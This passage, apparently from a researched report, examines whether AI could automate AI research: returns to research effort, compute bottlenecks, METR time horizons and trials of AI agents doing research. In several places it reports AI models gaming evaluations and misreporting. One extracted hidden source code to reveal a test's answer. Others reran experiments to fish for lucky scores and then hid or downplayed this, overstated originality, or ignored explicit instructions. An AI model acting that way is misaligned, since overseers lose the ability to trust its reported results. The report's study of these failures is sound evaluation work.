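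Narayanan therefore thinks the human bottleneck is worth protecting as well as likely to last. People do not have to approve every task, but they need to be involved at enough points to understand and correct the process. He thinks a fully closed loop is a better target for regulation than the size of a training run or a definition of superintelligence, and he welcomed a statement by OpenAI that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. If governments or companies followed this advice, people might remain central to AI research even after AI could do it without them. Their involvement would then not show that the sceptics had been right about AI's abilities.

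In Asterisk, each camp also qualifies its position. The *AI 2027* authors say that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI arrives, particularly if it matches the best people in most jobs long before it matches them in all. Narayanan and Kapoor think that external bottlenecks would stop recursive self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, but admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

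## Whether diminishing returns or scarce computing power would stop the loop

An AI that could do everything a researcher does might still not set off an intelligence explosion, because good ideas might become too hard to find or its developer might not have enough chips to test them. Economic models represent each problem with a number. The first is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The second is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. The critical value for both is 1, and the evidence does not show whether either number is above or below it.

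### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Forethought's example, which covers computer algorithms of all kinds, the typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States, a crude measure of research effort, grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought advises readers to be especially skeptical of this figure.

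The division works only if efficiency grows at a steady rate. Growth in effort then just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth shows how much each doubling of effort raises efficiency. When growth is unsteady, the method can mislead. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found that it probably overstates the returns in computer chess considerably. They used fuller statistical models to estimate r for five kinds of software. The table combines their ranges with the central estimates that Forethought took from the same work.

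| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.8 | |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. Chess, the one field whose central estimate is not above 1, has the best data, because ratings record how strong each version of a program was. Even in chess, the evidence that effort drives progress is weak, because a program that is improving quickly may also attract more contributors.

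Language models matter most for this question. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimate was higher for language models than for vision or reinforcement learning, and their 90% range for language models was above 1.

A second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for roughly two-thirds of research spending, so combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of methods grew about 3-fold a year. These figures put r at about 0.96, just below the critical value. The two methods therefore give opposite forecasts for the same technology, although both measures of effort are reasonable.

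Forethought's best guess for r was higher, between 1 and 4. The estimate for computer vision covers only training efficiency, and Forethought argued that counting improvements made after training could up to double r. Efficiency measures also largely miss new abilities, and counting those might double r again. Adjusting r upward for these reasons is reasonable, but nobody has measured how large the adjustments should be.

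### Why the data are weak

Counting papers misses research from other fields. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", an idea that owes much to work on computer vision. AI companies also learn from universities, which a count of only the companies' staff and chips leaves out. Ho and Whitfill think leaving out academic research probably makes r look too low. Academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would reduce the measured growth in effort.

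For most fields, the efficiency figures are only average growth rates, not records of how good the methods were each year, so researchers have to assume that progress was steady. That assumption may no longer hold because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A more serious difficulty is that some methods help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small runs and 2.5 a year at the frontier. Some of the apparent gains from research may therefore have depended on buying more chips.

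Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. Suppose a company has 10 units of compute. Improving its algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company buys more chips. A historical estimate of r would not reveal this limit, because companies were buying chips throughout the period it covers.

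They also suggest, more hopefully, that companies may have developed methods for large runs because they expected to be able to do them. A company with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that suited those chips, as university laboratories already do. It might then continue to make progress, though it would have to change direction first.

The value of r can also fall as research proceeds. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training consists of two equally expensive processes and AI is good at improving only one of them, even making that one free would only halve the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion and then stop.

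Finally, the historical estimates describe human research, and AI agents may run out of ideas sooner. METR tested this with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train faster. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. An agent found its first improvements much more cheaply, but had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but takes only the low-hanging fruit. The result comes from a single run, and a better model might find more improvements. But it suggests that a company can't replace a good researcher by letting a weaker one work for longer.

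### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out how much a better model would have to help research for the present loop to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with ECI, the index behind Naam's comparison of benchmarks and real work. Their calculation follows one improvement around the loop:

1. The efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. On that basis, 15% more research effort leads to 15% more efficiency.
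2. A 15% gain in efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about one point.
3. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher adds at least 15% to research effort.

One point separates two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

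The 9% is probably too high an estimate of the average effect, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the latest of the 16 points may have had a larger effect than the average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Their own summary of the evidence includes an estimate by Anson Ho that efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. If that figure replaces threefold, the return to research would be about 2 and the threshold about 7% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency has not sped up to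 match, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation helps organise the evidence, but it can't yet show whether the loop sustains itself.

### When labour grows and compute does not

Automation could multiply a company's research labour much faster than its supply of chips, leaving each automated researcher with fewer chips for experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research.

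Let L be labour and K experiment compute, each measured as a multiple of today's amount, and let σ (sigma) be the elasticity. If both inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for research output is:

output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. Suppose automation gives a company 100 times as much labour and no more compute. If σ is 1, output rises to √100, or 10 times its present level. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.5), or 1.98 times its present level. Unlimited labour would reduce the 0.005 to zero and leave 1 ÷ 0.5, so output could never more than double.

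| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |

The limit works like the one in Amdahl's law, with compute in place of the tasks that only people can do. It caps the speed of research, so progress would continue once research reached that speed. But if ideas kept getting harder to find, progress would eventually slow down.

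An elasticity slightly below 1 would still allow a large acceleration. At 0.83, research could become up to 32 times as fast, and with 100 times the labour the result would be similar to that for an elasticity of 1. The limit would matter much more later, as labour grew further. At 0.5, adding labour alone would barely speed up research.

Fixed compute also raises the value of r needed for progress to accelerate. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, doubling labour multiplies research effort by only √2, so r would have to be above 2. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, its share of research spending. Doubling labour then multiplies research effort by only ∛2, so r would have to be above 3. They conclude that all their estimates of r, once adjusted for this, fall below the critical value of 1. The value of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues used would fall to less than 0.5.

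Forethought made a smaller adjustment, halving its best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2. Much of the disagreement about a software explosion therefore comes from how high r is before the adjustment and how much of that value depended on growing compute. The full Ho and Whitfill adjustment is right only if better software doesn't reduce the compute that experiments need, which is one of the main points in dispute.

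### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at frontier AI companies. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have used much more compute per employee as a result.

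Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depended on how they measured compute. When they counted the raw amount of computation, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments close in size to a frontier training run a company could run, it was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

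Both results come from the same history. As a unit of computation became cheaper, companies bought far more computation per employee, which is what we would expect if it could replace labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with cheaper labour, which is what we would expect if they needed both.

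The choice matters because, in Whitfill and Wu's model, a software explosion is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, adding more labour eventually stops speeding up progress, and an explosion is possible only if past discoveries make later ones much easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

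Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much for research as for training, a ratio that came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Any constant ratio would give the same results, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also included staff who did no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

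The first result has another weakness. If raw computation were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. In one check, calculating the price of compute differently also reduced the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to say whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but nearly all the checks rely on the same assumption about research compute.

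Parker Whitfill is an author of this paper, the article with Ho, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, so the three are not independent. In a note for METR (2026), he and Tom Cunningham wrote that shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these possibilities, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

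### Getting more research from the same chips

Outside AI, economists usually find that labour and physical capital are complements. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between them at 0.7. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculated that figures from other industries would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson argued that such figures are a poor guide because they usually come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation might change it by a factor of thousands, and because they measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than making all workers cleverer or faster at thinking.

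The most direct reply to the compute objection is that research needs experiments, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency gave a company twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments, research effort would double too, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two.

A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are those close to the size of a frontier model, which need more compute as frontier models grow. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell because training runs grew faster than the chip supply. This is good evidence that research doesn't need a constant supply of near-frontier experiments, but total compute rose enormously over the same period, so it doesn't show that research can do without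 that growth.

Companies could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering a method that works only at that size. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If that holds generally, small experiments would miss many of the best ideas.

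Better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can find errors before a run starts, choose more promising ideas and stop a run once the result is clear. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times. The sample is very small and the answers are guesses, but a sixfold gain from talent alone is hard to reconcile with a limit of two.

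Some improvements need little compute, such as better instructions for a model or better tools around it. Davidson points out that research needs only one productive route that doesn't depend heavily on compute. But these routes may not lead far enough, because better tools can make a model much more useful without giving it the abilities that only a new training run would provide.

Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because a top speed of less than ten times today's seems implausible. This argument infers the elasticity from an intuition about speed, so it will not persuade someone who finds a low top speed believable. One reader of the article raised a different problem. Suppose a single slow researcher, Bob, had all of today's chips. If we start from Bob's output, the same formula implies that billions of superintelligent researchers could speed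 up progress only about fourfold, yet real companies already work far faster than Bob would. The formula's limits therefore depend heavily on whether labour or compute is scarcer at the start, and giving the two equal weights is only a convenient assumption.

Davidson, a leading supporter of the idea of a software explosion, takes the compute objection seriously. He put the chance of an explosion despite scarce compute at 10–40%, where an explosion means that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

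### The time it takes to train a model

Even with excellent ideas and enough chips, a company would still have to wait for its models to train. Suppose research were fast enough to double the efficiency of the company's methods every month, but each training run still took three months. Each new model would use methods eight times as efficient as the last one's. Efficiency would rise about 4,000-fold in a year, but the company could put a newly trained model to work on research only four times in that year. Ord expects this kind of fast but steady growth once the cycle reaches its minimum length.

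More chips would not necessarily shorten the wait for results. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that training runs and experiments include calculations that can't start until earlier ones have finished. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or a better method to shorten one long chain of calculations.

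More efficient training methods could shorten runs, but efficiency used for this can't also go toward a more capable model. In Forethought's example, training that took two months becomes 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to about three weeks and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Companies now choose long runs partly because they lose little by waiting. If progress were so fast that a model would be out of date within weeks, they would have good reason to choose shorter runs. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. The delay could still be long if the most important abilities came only from the largest runs.

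Trammell extends the point to research as a whole. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they learn. Trammell calls the tools for this "parallelization technology" and distinguishes three possibilities for a process that would otherwise explode. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, they don't slow the explosion. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate. Researchers can't use standard estimates of r to distinguish these cases, because human research teams never grew fast enough to reveal the difference.

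Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can share code and records without first needing years of education. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### What better measurements would look like

The most useful information for estimating r would come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, the number of researchers and engineers they employ, and their total R&D spending. Outsiders would also need a price index suited to AI research, because compute gets cheaper every year and wages don't. Measuring the same improvement at several model sizes would show how much past progress depended on larger runs.

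A direct test of research with fixed compute would be even better. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, though AI could also learn to produce and filter the data.

The elasticity is hard to measure from small changes in labour. Under the equal-weights formula, doubling a team's labour while its compute stays fixed would raise output by 33% if the elasticity were 0.5, 41% if it were 1 and 46% if it were 2. Ordinary differences between teams could hide these gaps. Ten times the labour would multiply output by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3, and those results would be much easier to tell apart. Few companies could give a team ten times as many people for an experiment, but they could give it ten times as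 many AI agents, as long as running the agents didn't use the compute set aside for the team's experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in this way. As a cheaper first step, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Trammell would measure the limits on parallel work by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for a fixed period. A group would be too large once extra agents mostly duplicated one another's work, and rerunning the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. For training time, companies could record how long each run takes and how much a model improves between full retrainings.

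Researchers can run some of these tests on small models. But finding out whether a method that works on a small model also works at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

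## Whether AI can do the whole of a researcher's job

If AI can't do some small part of a researcher's job, the people doing that part could still set the pace of research, as in the Amdahl's law model. Researchers have tested AI on most of the job, from the engineering at the bottom of CSET's ladder to decisions about direction near the top. AI does best on tasks with a fixed goal that a computer can check. It does much worse at inventing methods and at turning an open question into a result that experts accept, although newer models have made some progress there too.

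### Engineering and the time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in 2025 to express AI ability in human working time. Its suite has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the result of each one. METR hires skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then has an AI model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, amounts to this formula:

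chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task. Its chance on a 3-hour task is 1/(1 + ¼), or 80%, so its 80% time horizon is 3 hours.

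The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and the AI's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

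The estimates below come from METR itself, from Anthropic and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Approximate date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
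| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that forecast already looked much too low. But Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing someone doing them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

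Cheating made the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

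METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

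The trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow, and counting the testers' failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. The trend could also be affected if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

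Doubling the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in the models, and the doublings since early 2025 reflect more improvement than the ones just before them.

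*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an article from early 2026, attributes much of the recent pace of growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training uses a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so fast.

### Messy tasks and real work

METR's human testers start each task with no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The tasks are also far cleaner than the work in most jobs. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graders judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

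Software projects show the same gap. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. All the changes passed the automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

OpenAI published results from its own staff's requests in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An average across such different kinds of work is a poor guide to how well agents do any one of them.

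These data are the basis for Naam's comparison, in which the best model's benchmark horizon was 133 times OpenAI's internal one. When Naam compares each company's internal result with the benchmark estimate for the same model, the gap shrinks but is still 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. But Naam's figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI is the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. If they complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours.

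The two figures suggest that task length isn't the main reason agents fail at real work. With b equal to 1 in METR's formula, a model with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would complete only about 21% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents complete more than twice that share of long tasks, yet still fail a fifth of short ones. Missing context, vague instructions and impossible requests could cause failures on tasks of any length, so better information about a project might help agents more than the ability to work for longer.

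Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

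The 76% success rate depends on another copy of Claude, which judged whether each session had succeeded and might have missed faults that an engineer would discover weeks later. Staff also chose which tasks to delegate, so the mix changed from month to month. Engineers who learn what a model does well will give it more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They may also respond to a better model by giving it harder work, which lowers the rate. Because the rate depends on which tasks staff delegate, it can't show that Anthropic's models are better than OpenAI's.

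On very long but well-specified projects, AI can already do more than these figures suggest. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *Import AI*, describes MirrorCode, a benchmark of long programming tasks from Epoch AI and METR. Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, and Epoch AI and METR believe the same task would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. No model had solved the hardest tasks.

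### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

AI has nearly mastered reproducing other people's experiments. According to Anthropic, AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which tests this skill, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

With each new release, Anthropic also runs a test that involves more trial and error. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

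Anthropic cautions that a company could not speed up its real training by nearly this much. The gain depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and companies have presumably removed most of the waste from code that runs on thousands of expensive chips. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code. Still, the test covers only research with a fixed goal and a clear score for every attempt.

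The gain was smaller when people and AI worked together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task and had no group without AI, but it does show that a better model can save researchers a lot of time even when they already have a good one.

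Recent models have also come close to strong human work on a longer problem. Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, gives an agent one chip for 24 hours, with no internet access, and asks it to write a program that compresses a body of data as much as possible. The program must restore the data exactly, and its own size counts towards the total. Claude Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of the human reference, a compressor called NNCP, and its attempt cost $443. The previous version, Fable 5.1, produced a result 9% larger than the reference. But a model may know from its training how NNCP works, so the test is better evidence of the ability to carry out a difficult plan than of originality.

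AI has done at least one part of real model development by itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from a fairly vague prompt. This is much closer to building a successor than any of these tests, but Sol presumably had OpenAI's existing methods to follow. A model that trains smaller models with established methods helps its developers, but it isn't yet producing anything better than itself.

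In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't require the system to do these tasks reliably, and OpenAI's later figure of 46% for much shorter tasks suggests that it often fails at them. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would also work under human supervision, by March 2028.

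### Inventing a method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery comparable to one that human researchers had recently made (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours on specialised chips, without internet access, and told it to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the gains from the models' techniques with the gain from SDPO.

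Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% after Epoch AI allowed for the extra time and excluded improvements outside the task. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups were misleading. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original their techniques were. Researchers had to check every result by hand, and full automation would have to remove the need for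 such work.

Newer models had an advantage, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and the model still did not match the original result. So besides lacking ideas, the models struggled to make a known idea work, which is surprising given Anthropic's 52-fold result. The likely explanation is that a program's speed can be measured quickly, whereas judging a training technique requires long runs with noisy results.

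This was one task based on one paper. The standard was demanding because the SDPO paper was a successful human project, and many human projects fail. Epoch AI didn't give the same problem and budget to a group of human researchers, so no one knows how many would have reached even 15%.

The company Prime Intellect got a somewhat more encouraging result from the NanoGPT training competition. It cut off the agents' internet access, hoping they would stop relying on other people's entries. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning techniques resembled published ones. But Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, and they differed from the others in which experiments they chose, how they interpreted noisy results, and how carefully they worked. If current training methods couldn't teach models to choose experiments, we would expect all the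 models to be about equally bad at it.

The best result in AI's favour comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours of work, with computing that cost about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared findings with one another.

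People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents also had far more working time than the two researchers. Still, their work seems to be more than engineering. The results may differ from those of Epoch AI's test largely because the human baselines were different, since a week's work by two people is much easier to beat than a technique good enough to publish.

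### From a question to a finished paper

A whole research project requires deciding what would count as an answer, dropping approaches that aren't working, and writing up a result that other researchers believe. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested all of this at once in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which Salvaggio and Kapoor both cite. Existing tests either used narrow tasks with checkable answers or sent AI-written papers to ordinary peer review, which is overstretched and partly a matter of luck. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers.

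Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents managed the engineering, but they abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring, how often to get an automated review and how long the paper could be. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced the same kinds of failure.

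Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who had spent months on their own answer might have judged a different one harshly. Both models are also older than the best ones now available. But the agents' failure to follow plain instructions doesn't depend on the graders' taste. The agents also gave up early on difficult aims, which is more worrying for anyone hoping to automate research because it isn't clear that more time or more chips would have fixed it.

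More recent tests of open-ended work have not reversed this result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a November benchmark from Synthetic Sciences with 25 machine learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours and powerful chips, and must design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell short of the target.

Epoch AI has also tried to automate its own staff's work, including graphic design and the planning of research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI by the standards they apply to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. Since a research plan with one serious flaw may be useless, this score doesn't mean that AI could take over 65% of the jobs. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including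 the two strongest on Epoch AI's general index of ability, met the standard for an employee. Much of Epoch AI's work differs from building frontier models, but both involve planning research projects.

### Whether research taste is a lasting gap

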